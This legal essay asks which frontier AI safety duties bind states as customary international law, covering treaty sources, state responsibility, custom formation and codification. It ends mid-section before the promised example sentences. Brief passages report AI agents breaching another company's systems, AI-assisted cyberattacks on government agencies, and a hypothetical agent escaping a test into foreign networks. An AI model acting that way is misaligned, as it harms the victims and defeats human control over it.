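# Which frontier AI safety obligations already bind states as customary international law

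## What it means for an AI safety duty to bind a state

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Diplomats had immunity under such rules long before governments wrote them into a treaty. No treaty deals specifically with the catastrophic risks of the most capable AI systems, so a government that wants to know what states already owe each other in this field has to look largely to customary law.

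### Frontier AI and the harms that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines general-purpose models and systems as those that can do many kinds of task in different contexts, such as producing text, images or audio. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models fit this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not, however well it reads them. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next, so a rule that applied to frontier AI by name would need some way to update which models it covers, while a rule that applied to a level of risk would not.

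Very few states host frontier AI developers. In July 2026, a panel of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published a preliminary report on AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the panel estimated that the United States has around three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%. Companies headquartered in those two countries also build most frontier models. A duty to supervise developers would therefore fall mainly on the US and Chinese governments, and nearly all other states would be potential victims who could bring claims under it.

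*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Effects on jobs are largely a domestic matter. The dangers that most concern relations between states are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

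An intruder into a computer network has to find a weakness, steal credentials, move deeper and extract data. AI can perform many of these steps faster than a person, and sometimes without human help. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used American AI tools against nine Mexican government agencies.

In biology, the fear is that chatbots give untrained people access to specialised knowledge, but the evidence here is less settled. RAND, a US policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that making a working biological weapon would still take expert skill and laboratory work, as The Straits Times also reported. Models have improved a good deal since then. But according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues also saw substantial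 uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world danger, given the practical barriers to making such weapons.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these dangers. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel was responding to a breach of one company's systems by AI agents that another company was testing, and it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute went further and found broad agreement that catastrophic AI risk is a realistic possibility in the short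 to medium term. They added that an AI "kill switch" has not yet been proven to work, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

Clear evidence of a danger may also come too late for governments to act on it, a problem that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* treats as a central challenge for them. A law that only assigns blame after the damage would be of limited use against such harms, which explains the interest in duties to act beforehand.

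### Where international law comes from

Law-making between states is decentralised, so no parliament can enact an AI safety law for all of them. Under the working test in Crawford's *Sources of International Law*, a candidate rule may count as international law if at least one recognised source attests it. The usual list of sources is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Article 38 is worded only as an instruction to the judges on what to apply, but lawyers use it well outside the court. Shaw's textbook *International Law* says it is widely recognised as the most authoritative and complete statement of the sources of international law.

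The first source is the treaty. A treaty binds the states that have joined it and generally no others. If fifty states agreed by treaty to test every frontier model before release, and China did not join, the treaty would place no duty on China.

The second is custom, which Article 38 describes as "a general practice accepted as law". To identify it, lawyers look at what states do and whether they regard it as legally required. A customary rule binds every state, including those that never signed anything and those that came into existence after the rule did. The only recognised exception is for a state that objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming. This reach is custom's main attraction for AI safety, since a customary duty would bind the United States and China without a signature from either. The drawback is vagueness, because custom develops from the conduct of many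 states, and there has been little conduct so far concerning a technology this young. An argument that custom already governs frontier AI will therefore usually apply an old, general rule to new facts.

The third source listed in Article 38 is "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", which judges take from national legal systems and adapt to relations between states. According to the Peace Palace Library's *General Principles of Law*, they apply where neither treaty nor custom governs a matter. A typical example is the principle that whoever wrongfully causes damage must repair it. Such principles can bind all states, as custom does, but they are too broad to include a rule on how to test a language model.

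A voluntary norm is a standard that states agree to follow without accepting it as law, so it falls outside Article 38. Most declarations that governments sign at AI summits are of this kind. Ignoring one may damage a state's reputation and lead other states to respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, though they cannot claim that the state broke the law. The UN panel's findings do not bind states either, since its mandate is to give policy-relevant advice without prescribing policy.

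Under Article 38, court judgments are only a "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is, alongside the writings of leading scholars. Article 59 makes each judgment binding only on the parties and only in that case. So a ruling in a dispute between two states over a polluted river does not bind a third state, though the customary rule that the judges identified in reaching it can. The Court may also give advisory opinions on legal questions from authorised UN bodies (Article 65). Lawyers treat these opinions, like judgments, as weighty evidence of rules that exist independently of them.

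A duty can bind a state even if no court can enforce it. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction for the particular case, through a treaty, or by a standing declaration under Article 36 of its Statute. The United States withdrew its standing declaration in the 1980s, and China has none. A state injured by an AI system from either country might well have a valid legal claim but no court that can hear it.

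Breaching a binding AI safety duty would have legal consequences that do not follow from failing to meet a non-binding expectation. A state that breaches an international obligation must stop the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. The injured state may also take countermeasures to induce the state in breach to comply. These are proportionate steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending an obligation owed to that state.

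### How a state answers for a private company

Private companies develop most frontier AI, and customary international law does not place safety duties on companies directly. A developer that releases a dangerous model may break the national law of the country where it works, and its victims may sue it in a national court, but the party that has broken international law, if any, is normally a state.

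The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Courts and scholars generally treat the Articles as a statement of customary international law, although they are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly commended them to governments and left their future status open. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Conduct includes omissions, and it is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own.

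Attribution is simplest for the organs of the state, such as ministries, courts and armed forces (Article 4). If an army unit relies on an AI system to choose a target, the resulting strike is the state's act. Article 5 adds bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. An example would be a security firm that has statutory power to decide who may cross a border and leaves the decision to a model.

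Outside these cases, the conduct of private persons counts as the state's own only in narrow circumstances. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold is high. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the genocide at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, because Serbia had not directed or effectively controlled the operations in which Bosnian Serb forces committed it. Serbia's support for those forces with money and supplies was not enough. By that standard, giving an AI company subsidies, cheap electricity or even large contracts does not make the company's conduct the government's own. A commentary in Mondaq, a collection of articles by law firms, concludes that states may finance harmful AI operations, or profit from them, and still avoid responsibility.

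Article 11 attributes conduct to a state if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the Court treated it from then on as an act of Iran. A government that took over a hacking campaign begun by a domestic firm's AI agents would be in a comparable position, but publicly approving of the campaign would probably not be enough.

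A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm done by others, and for frontier AI this second kind of responsibility is the more important one. In the Srebrenica case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its treaty duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the people who carried out the genocide and failed to prevent it. The killings themselves remained the act of others. Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country. The neighbour does not have to show that the company acted for its government. It can argue that the government's regulators knew of the danger, had the power to do something about it and did nothing.

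That argument works only if some rule required the government to act, and the Articles on State Responsibility do not contain one. The Articles are secondary rules, which determine when a state has breached a duty and what follows from the breach. The duties themselves, called primary rules, must come from a treaty, custom or a general principle of law. For new technologies, many of these primary rules are uncertain or underdeveloped, as the Mondaq commentary also notes.

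Some lawyers doubt that the scheme can cope with AI at all. Sayapin argues in *International Law for a Fragile World* that autonomous systems loosen the link between a human decision and its outcome, so that attribution remains formally possible but loses much of its substance. In his view, international law is built around actors, while the risk comes from systems that no single actor controls. This objection is strong when the claim is that a state acted through a machine, but weaker when the claim is that it failed to supervise a developer, because the question is then what officials did, including whether they had a licensing office and read the test results. Proof may still be hard, especially proof of what the officials could have foreseen.

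### Seven candidate duties

There is no shortage of proposals for what states ought to do. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) describes a set from an Indian think tank, with common safety standards, testing before deployment, incident reports within 72 hours and global coordination. The Turing Institute researchers want binding rules and international verification. Sayapin would make risk assessment, information-sharing and joint oversight primary obligations. He writes that states "should be required" to do more, which is the language of reform, and a deadline of 72 hours is the sort of detail that custom seldom supplies. Yet some of the proposals may overlap with duties that states already have under older and more general rules. Seven candidates cover most of the ground:

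1. Prevent serious harm abroad from AI developed at home. The state would have to make a reasonable effort to keep developers on its territory from causing or enabling grave damage in other countries.
2. Assess dangerous models before release. Either the state itself or the developer, under the state's orders, would examine whether a model could, for instance, help to make a pathogen or evade human control, while there is still time to hold it back.
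3. Warn other states of incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test and entered foreign networks, the government that learned of it would have to tell the governments at risk.
4. Cooperate. This could mean anything from answering a neighbour's questions to managing a shared danger together, and the content of the duty is a good part of the dispute about it.
5. Keep human control over weapons. Here the state's own armed forces are the subject, and private developers matter only as suppliers. Governments have been debating "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of arms.
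6. License or cap training. A developer would need a permit before training a model above a certain size or capability, or the state would forbid such training altogether.
7. Accept inspection. The state would have to let foreign or international inspectors into data centres and laboratories on its territory. Without that, other governments must rely on intelligence, on what companies choose to publish and on the host state's word.

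## How lawyers establish that a customary rule exists

Each of the seven candidate duties binds as custom only if it passes a test that states and courts have developed over about a century. The standard guide to the test is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Its 16 Conclusions are guidance, not a treaty, but the Commission based them on the approach that states, international courts and most scholars already followed. The UN General Assembly annexed the final text to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* the same year. The same test applies in every field of international law, so an AI safety duty must meet it however new the technology or great the danger.

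### Practice and acceptance as law

The wording of Article 38, "a general practice accepted as law", contains two elements, and a customary rule needs both. Practice covers what states do, say officially, legislate or deliberately refrain from doing. Acceptance as law, which lawyers also call *opinio juris*, is the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Rolling out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, the International Law Commission's example, is only a habit because nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief that no practice supports is "mere aspiration" and doesn't create a rule either.

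Under Conclusion 3, each element needs its own proof. If a national court refuses to try a foreign minister, the refusal is practice, and the judges' reasons may show that they believed international law required it. One document may therefore help prove both elements, but a lawyer must assess it separately for each and cannot infer the belief from the conduct alone. A lawyer may also start with a text that seems to express a shared legal conviction and then look for conduct that matches it. This order is more likely for AI because governments have so far declared more than they have done.

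Colombia failed this test in 1950, when it argued before the International Court of Justice that Latin American custom let a state that sheltered a fugitive in its embassy decide alone whether his offence was political. The Court found too much contradiction in what governments had done and said, and too much political expediency behind it, to identify any constant usage accepted as law.

### What counts as practice

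State practice can come from any branch of a state and includes statutes, court decisions, military operations, diplomatic notes and administrative guidance to private firms. What companies do on their own initiative does not count. If a developer chooses to check whether its models can help with biological weapons, the checks add nothing to custom, though a government order requiring them would. Much of the AI industry's safety work therefore does not count as state practice.

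A lawyer must also look at each state's conduct as a whole. A central government's conduct usually carries more weight than that of a part of a federation, so an AI statute from California would count for less than one from Congress. Conduct unknown to other states, such as a classified model evaluation, cannot help establish a customary rule until they learn of it.

Governments disagree about how far official statements count as state practice. The International Law Commission treats them as practice alongside physical acts and ranks neither above the other. In written comments to the Commission before it finished the Conclusions, Israel argued that statements should count only where the alleged rule itself governs statements, as a ban on threats does. The United States wanted more emphasis on operational conduct, which it considered the best evidence in many cases. On Israel's view, a minister's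 speech about AI safety might still show what a government believes the law to be, but evidence of practice would have to come from licences, inspections and enforcement.

Inaction is harder to interpret than words or deeds, and the leading case on it concerns a collision at sea. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may bring criminal charges after a collision, and pointed out that other states had hardly ever done so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, split evenly in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. In the judgment, available from WorldCourts, the majority reasoned that the rarity of prosecutions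 showed at most that states had often abstained, and that abstention could support a custom only if states had been conscious of a duty to abstain. The majority saw signs that they had not been, since national courts had ruled both ways and neither France nor Germany appeared to have protested when Italian and Belgian courts took such cases.

Most states have no AI model to release, so by the same reasoning, the fact that they have never released a dangerous one is not evidence of what they think the law requires.

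In its comments to the Commission, the United States cited *Lotus* for the principle that states are free to act unless a rule restricts them. On this view, a government that lets companies train untested models needs no legal permission, and a state that complains must establish the duty. Judge Loder, who dissented in *Lotus*, thought this view went against the spirit of international law. The Commission did not settle who bears the burden of proof in general, but a lawyer who asks a court to find an AI duty should expect to bear it.

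### How much practice, and how quickly

Under Conclusion 8, practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". There is no fixed threshold for the number of states. The participating states should include those that had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule and should reflect the different interests and regions involved.

In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice showed how hard it can be to establish a customary rule. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, which means drawing a boundary on which every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. This would have left West Germany with a small share because its coast curves inwards. West Germany had not joined the 1958 treaty that provided for equidistance, so its neighbours argued that the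 method had become custom and cited some fifteen boundaries as evidence.

The Court found several faults with the fifteen examples. More than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon would, and were presumably just applying it. It could only guess at the motives of the others. Almost all of the boundaries ran between opposite coasts, while Germany's dispute was about adjacent ones. Fifteen was a very small share of the seabed boundaries that states might need to draw. The Court added that even many more examples would not have been enough without evidence that the states believed themselves legally bound.

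In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice considered a treaty that had been in force for less than five years. It held that a customary rule can form in a short time if state practice in that period, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", is both extensive and virtually uniform. The International Law Commission agrees, but insists that some time must pass, so there is no "instant custom". A customary rule on AI could in principle form within a few years, but it would be difficult to find enough comparable conduct in that time.

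State practice does not have to be perfectly consistent to establish a customary rule. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), which arose from American support for armed rebels, the International Court of Justice applied rules against force and intervention that states have often broken. The Court required only that conduct be generally consistent with a rule, and held that departures should normally be treated as breaches of it, not as signs of a new rule. It added that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the exception really applies.

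Suppose two governments each allow a company to release a model without the usual tests. If one admits a legal duty to test but pleads an emergency, and the other denies that the duty exists, only the second government's conduct counts against the duty.

### What shows acceptance as law

Under Conclusion 9, state practice creates no customary rule if it rests only on reasons such as convenience, politics or courtesy. Nor does conduct that merely complies with a domestic statute or a treaty. If an official blocks the release of a model because national law requires it, a lawyer citing this as evidence of custom must still show that the country passed the law because it believed international law required it.

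The clearest evidence is a state's public statement that international law requires, permits or forbids the conduct. Diplomatic protests, published legal opinions and court decisions can also help. Legislation usually reflects a political choice, but it is stronger evidence if the government tells its parliament that customary law requires it. The International Law Commission also gives more weight to conduct that disadvantages the state. If a government held back a profitable national AI model and cited a duty to its neighbours, that would be better evidence than a dozen governments with no AI industry endorsing the same duty at a conference.

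The belief must be shared by the states that engage in the practice and by those in a position to react to it. Broad and representative acceptance is enough if there is little or no objection. Under Conclusion 10, a state's failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction, usually because the practice affected that state's interests, and the state had the knowledge, time and ability to respond.

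Several governments thought even this was too generous. The Czech Republic commented that states keep quiet for diplomatic reasons, because they lack staff or because they have no direct interest. This objection is especially strong for AI. Few foreign ministries can judge what a new model can do, and many depend on the companies that build the models, so governments' silence after a release is weak evidence that they consider it lawful.

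Under Conclusion 15, a state is exempt from a customary rule as a persistent objector only if it objected while the rule was forming, made the objection clear to other states, and has maintained it ever since. The state must prove that it meets these conditions. If a significant number of states object, the general rule never forms and no state needs an exemption.

Whether a state can opt out of a duty to supervise AI developers depends on whether that duty is a new rule or an old rule about dangerous activities applied to AI. The United States or China can still object in time to a new rule. The time for objecting to an old one passed long before language models existed, so a government that dislikes the result could contest how the rule applies to AI but could not opt out.

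### Whether courts find rules or deduce them

The two-element test is inductive in form. Lawyers collect evidence of state conduct and infer the rule from it. Because there is so little conduct to collect on AI, advocates of AI duties tend to deduce a specific duty from a broad principle instead. A chamber of the International Court of Justice seemed to exclude that method in 1984, when it said that custom rests on induction from practice and not on deduction from preconceived ideas.

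Stefan Talmon, a law professor at Bonn, observed in an abstract in International Law Reporter's *Talmon* (2014) that the Court has hardly ever stated its method for identifying custom. He found a mixture of induction, deduction and plain assertion. A reply to him, EJIL: Talk!'s *Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies to Identify Customary*, tentatively attributed the use of assertion to limitations of the existing methods, though its writer admitted that the Court's reasons are a matter for speculation. Omri Sender and Michael Wood, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on custom, deny that assertion is a method at all. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, they see it as just a way of stating a familiar conclusion. That may well explain why a court would assert a rule on diplomatic immunity, but it could not justify asserting a duty to license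 AI training, because no such duty is already familiar.

In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice rejected one deduction from a broad principle and accepted another. It refused to treat equidistance as a logical consequence of the basic theory of the continental shelf. Yet it held that the three states had to negotiate in good faith, describing this duty as a special application of a principle underlying all international relations. It did not survey past seabed negotiations to establish the duty. The second deduction succeeded because a general duty to settle disputes peacefully plainly includes negotiating over a disputed boundary, whereas the idea of a continental shelf does not imply any particular way of drawing the line.

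The International Law Commission takes a similar middle course. It permits deduction as a cautious aid, particularly where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general one that itself comes from practice accepted as law. On that approach, a lawyer may argue that a general duty to take care over dangerous activities covers AI development, provided that the general duty is supported by practice and is not confined to rivers or factories. The argument weakens as the proposed rule becomes more detailed. A lawyer would need separate evidence of practice to show which models a government must test, how large a training run needs a permit or how many hours a government has to report an incident, because the general duty does not specify these details.

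### Whether the host states have a veto

Specially affected states are those whose practice carries particular weight because the subject concerns them most. The Commission calls their participation an "indispensable factor", but says that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power. A rule about foreign investment, for example, specially affects both the states that export capital and those that receive it.

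The United States and China, the two countries that dominate frontier AI, both asked the International Law Commission to give the idea of specially affected states more weight. The United States wanted the term written into Conclusion 8. Israel and the Netherlands went further and wanted the practice of specially affected states to outweigh that of other states. China asked for "fuller consideration" of these states and would include any country, large or small, that has a concrete interest in a field and actual influence over its rules. The Commission strengthened its commentary, which in an earlier draft had used only the phrase "important factor", but it kept the term out of the Conclusion.

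The United States has claimed that specially affected states can block a customary rule. In 1995, it told the International Court of Justice that no custom against nuclear weapons could arise over the objection of the states that had them. The Court found no customary ban in 1996, partly because many states still relied on nuclear deterrence, but Heller (2018) notes in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* that it did not rule on the American claim. Two dissenting judges thought that nuclear weapons specially affected every state. Heller called the American approach "fatally flawed" in *New Essay* (2017), his summary for Opinio Juris, and he concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give poorer states considerable power over custom.

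*The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) reports that, on the orthodox reading, a new rule needs the support of specially affected states, though that support may not be enough to create it. The paper cites one commentator who thinks that a single such state cannot veto a rule but that several together can. Nobody has established how many are needed for a veto.

The answer also depends on which states count as specially affected. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, argues that they should include states that bear the consequences of a practice. He draws on a judge's view that fishing rules specially affected Iceland because its economy depended on fish, and on Pakistan's argument in the recent climate proceedings before the Court that the doctrine is not only for powerful states. The Court did not address Pakistan's argument in its opinion. For AI,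 Sulaiman's approach would include countries whose hospitals or power grids are exposed to AI-enabled attacks. That is fair to the likely victims, but such attacks could reach almost any country, so the category might become too broad to distinguish some states from others.

The United States and China are the main hosts of frontier developers, so they belong to this category on any of these readings. Neither has an established legal veto, but if both rejected a new rule on training or release, the remaining practice would come largely from governments with no frontier developer to supervise, and a court would have good reason to find it unrepresentative. Their opposition would have much less effect on an old, general duty that already binds them.

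### An invented case: sixty testing laws

Suppose that 60 states, not including the United States or China, require companies to test AI models before sale. All 60 governments say that they want to protect consumers, and none mentions international law. There is some practice but no acceptance as law, so there is no customary rule. The steps below change one fact at a time and keep all earlier changes.

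1. The number of states rises from 60 to 150. Practice is now widespread, but the reason for it is still consumer protection. There is no rule, because in *North Sea Continental Shelf* the Court held that frequency alone is not enough.
2. The 150 governments declare that they test because international law obliges every state to do so, for the protection of other countries. Both elements now have serious support. Whether a rule exists is open to dispute, since the two states with most of the developers have taken no part. American lawyers would say no, while a follower of Sulaiman could reply that many of the 150 are specially affected as potential victims.
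3. The United States and China pass similar laws and give the same legal reason. If the remaining states raise little or no objection, a rule has probably appeared, even if all this took only three or four years. It would cover just what the laws have in common. If some require outside testers and others let companies test their own models, custom requires a test but not an outside tester.
4. China objects instead, from the first proposals onwards, and never wavers. If a court still considers the practice general without it, the rule binds other states and China is exempt as a persistent objector. If the United States objects as well, the likelier result is that there is no rule for anyone.

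In the example of the 60 consumer laws, a neighbouring state injured by an untested model might still have a claim without proving any custom about AI testing. It would have to show an older duty to take reasonable care and persuade a court that, for a model this dangerous, reasonable care included a test.

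## How stating existing law differs from making new law

Lawyers who want to rely on an older duty of care usually cite a text in which experts have already written it down, because that is easier than starting from diplomatic notes and court files. The text often comes from the International Law Commission. Bordin (2014) observes in *Reflections of Customary International Law* that courts and governments increasingly treat the Commission's texts as "reflections of customary international law". But the Commission also has the job of proposing new rules, so readers have to work out whether a given sentence states existing law or proposes new law.

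### Two tasks in one Statute

Article 15 of the International Law Commission's Statute, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1947, distinguishes codification from progressive development. Codification is "the more precise formulation and systematization of rules of international law" in fields that already have extensive state practice, precedent and scholarly doctrine. Progressive development is the preparation of draft treaties on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, or on which state practice has not yet developed the law far enough. Lawyers often call the law as it stands *lex lata* and the law as somebody would like it to be *lex ferenda*.

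Codification can add to a vague duty by making it more precise, and it is often hard to say when the drafter has started to make new law. Progressive development can include subjects on which some law already exists, if state practice has not sufficiently developed it. Frontier AI falls mostly into this category, since general duties exist but states have done little to apply them to AI.

Governments disagreed in 1947 about how far the new International Law Commission should go, and the introduction to the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission* calls some of the resulting compromises awkward. Murphy's *Codification Progressive Development or Scholarly Analysis* (2023) says the Statute originally provided for separate projects to codify existing law and to develop new law. That separation did not last, and the Commission's *About the Commission* says work on a topic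 usually involves both, in a balance that varies with the topic.

### Why the label is often missing

The Commission often, but not always, states in its commentaries which provisions reflect custom and which are proposals. Its recent work on the immunity of state officials shows why. Foreign courts generally cannot try an official for acts performed in an official capacity, but draft article 7 would remove this protection for nine crimes, including genocide, torture and aggression.

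The Commission prefers consensus, but in April 2026 it had to vote on the article. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, report 23 votes in favour, 4 against and 3 abstentions. A vote in favour did not necessarily mean that a member thought the exceptions were already law. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Explanation of vote*, supported the article as a desirable development but said he was not endorsing it as established custom. He also doubted that practice supported even the "discernible trend" claimed in an earlier commentary. When an article is not labelled as existing or new law, members who disagree about which it is can still support the same text.

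Claudio Grossman Guiloff, the special rapporteur who led the drafting, saw merit in not making the distinction for another reason, which was that the articles were meant as the basis for a treaty and states should have ample opportunity to discuss them. This makes sense if a treaty follows, since every state that joins will have accepted the rule whether or not it was already law. But a treaty may take decades or never come, and judges can cite the draft in the meantime. Bordin argues that the missing distinction, together with the prescriptive wording and the Commission's standing, helps make such texts look like the most authoritative statement of custom. A proposal for new law that isn't labelled as one can therefore gain more authority than state practice would justify.

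### What turns on the label

When a text codifies an existing customary rule, the rule binds even states that reject the text, because the obligation comes from custom, unless they persistently objected while the rule was forming. A new rule binds only the states that accept it, usually by joining a treaty, until general practice and acceptance as law turn it into custom.

This difference decided part of the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. Denmark and the Netherlands invoked the equidistance method against West Germany, but the method had started as a proposal by the International Law Commission. After examining the drafting history, the International Court of Justice found that the Commission had proposed it "with considerable hesitation, somewhat on an experimental basis", and at most as *lex ferenda* (law as it should be). If the drafting history had shown a settled rule, staying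 out of the treaty would not have helped West Germany.

The same would be true of a Commission article on AI testing that the United States rejected. A country injured by an untested American model could still rely on the duty to test and claim reparation if the article codified custom, but it would need some other rule if the article was a proposal.

### Three ways a text can relate to custom

Under Conclusion 11 of the International Law Commission's 2018 Conclusions on identification of customary international law, a treaty rule can reflect a customary rule in three ways. The treaty may codify a custom that existed when it was concluded, crystallize one that had begun to emerge, or later give rise to a general practice accepted as law, which creates a new custom. The treaty's text alone is not enough to establish any of the three.

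A treaty may record a rule that already exists. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, and the General Assembly had affirmed the same two years earlier. In 1951 the International Court of Justice advised that the principles underlying the Convention bind states even without a treaty obligation. Wording such as "confirm" is strong evidence of what the negotiating governments believed, but it is only one piece of evidence that a rule is custom, because governments can be wrong about existing practice and custom may have changed since they signed.

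A treaty may also complete a rule that has started to form, a process lawyers call crystallisation. One example is the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Coastal states increasingly claimed such zones while they were negotiating what became the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. By 1985, nine years before the Convention entered into force, the Court considered it "incontestable" that state practice had made the zone part of customary law.

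Finally, a treaty may start a rule that later practice turns into custom. The Hague Regulations of 1907 on land warfare are the usual example. The states that drafted them wanted to revise the existing laws and customs of war, not just codify them. But the Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that by 1939 civilised nations had come to recognise the rules as declaring the customs of war, and the International Court of Justice treated them as custom in 2004.

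This last route is the hardest to prove, since the parties may only be complying with the treaty. The International Law Commission therefore gives particular weight to how parties act toward non-parties and how non-parties act toward each other. If nearly every state joined a treaty on testing AI models, almost no non-parties would be left to show that testing had become custom. A state that later withdrew could then argue that it no longer had any duty to test.

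The appearance of the same clause in many treaties does not prove that it is customary law. Guinea once relied on the large number of investment treaties to argue that the customary rules on protecting companies' shareholders had changed. The Court replied that the treaties could equally show the opposite, since states may agree to special rules because the general law is different. Dozens of bilateral agreements on AI testing might likewise show only that governments thought they had no duty to test without them. A failed negotiation, however, may contribute to custom. In 1974 the Court accepted that rules on fishing had developed through practice based on debates and near-agreements at a conference that ended without a treaty on the point.

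### Signs that a reader can use

The commentary is the first place to look. A statement that a provision "reflects customary international law" is a claim about existing law, while words such as "trend" or "desirable" suggest something less. Treaty preambles can also help. Colombia lost its asylum case partly because a treaty it cited as codification stated in its preamble that it modified an earlier treaty. Some commentaries are still hard to classify. The 2022 commentary on the immunity exceptions appealed to both codification and progressive development, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Of continuous controversies and unfinished tasks* shows.

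The authorities in the footnotes need close scrutiny, however many there are. Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) reports two objections by Commission members. George Rodrigo Bandeira Galindo of Brazil pointed out that the case law came mostly from developed countries. Mathias Forteau of France noted that the rapporteur's report relied on criminal cases without indicating, for any of them, whether the official's home state had claimed immunity. A conviction where nobody raised immunity is weak evidence that immunity does not apply. A list of national AI laws cited as evidence of custom would need the same scrutiny.

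Verbs are a more ambiguous sign. In 2026 the Commission's drafting committee changed "shall" to "should" in a provision on claiming immunity in writing. *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) reports that some states had worried that mandatory wording might not match custom. But the committee kept "shall" in a provision on what a notification must contain, because the information was important to the official's home state. "Should" is therefore a fairly good sign that a sentence is a recommendation, but "shall" may express either existing law or a strong proposal.

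The form of an International Law Commission document is only a limited guide to whether it states existing law or makes new law. The Articles on State Responsibility largely state custom, though they never became a treaty, and the Commission's 2022 principles on protecting the environment in armed conflict contain both existing rules and recommendations. Articles do suggest a future treaty, and Jalloh (2026) reports in *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* that a minority of members preferred guidelines or model provisions for immunity because the law was so disputed. Conclusions usually aim to clarify. Santalova explains in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission chose the phrase "elements of clarification" for its current draft conclusions on non-binding agreements to signal that they do not prescribe anything.

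The value of a finding by the International Law Commission depends on its sources and on how far the work has advanced, but "above all upon States' reception" of it, in the Commission's words, so even a confidently worded commentary is poor evidence of custom if many governments have rejected it.

### What governments told the UN's legal committee

Governments voice much of this reaction in the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, where all 193 member states discuss legal questions. In the autumn 2025 debate on the Commission's work, the United Arab Emirates called the distinction between codification and progressive development "critical" and linked the Commission's authority to respecting it. It was particularly strict about the sources of law, arguing that clarifying what counts as a source means describing current law and cannot involve creating new law. It feared that a loosely defined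 category of general principles would let lawyers bypass the requirements of custom and "create obligations where none exist".

Immunity divided governments more sharply. Evgeny Zagaynov, the Commission's Russian member, counted 54 delegations that addressed the exceptions to immunity in the committee. Eight said the exceptions reflected custom, 15 said they did not, and 31 took neither position. Some caution is warranted because Zagaynov opposed the article, and Fedorov and colleagues, who reported the count, worked as his assistants. The count still illustrates that a long list of speakers may reveal little about whether states accept a rule as law.

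Written comments by governments show the same split. The Lieber Institute article names nine states, including Austria, Chile and Spain, that saw the exceptions as existing or at least evolving custom, and seven, including Brazil, Japan, Russia and the United States, that saw them as neither. The United Arab Emirates went further and considered the subject unripe even for progressive development. In comments that the International Law Commission published, Australia asked for the commentaries to state clearly which articles codify an existing rule and which develop the law. According to the United Nations, the United Kingdom had made a similar point about a different topic in the committee in 2019.

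In October 2026 the committee held a separate debate on the rule of law. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam pledges to advance rule of law at home* reports that delegates praised UN bodies for both codifying and developing the law, and wanted international law to reflect the practice of different regions, especially developing countries. The regional concern matters for AI because a commentary that relied mainly on American, European and Chinese regulation would invite the objection that Galindo raised about immunity. The committee began debating the Commission's 2025 and 2026 sessions later that month, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*.

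### Three sentences about AI

The distinction is easier to apply to concrete wording. Each of the following sentences could appear in a future draft on AI, with the same "must" and no label to show whether it states existing law or makes new law.

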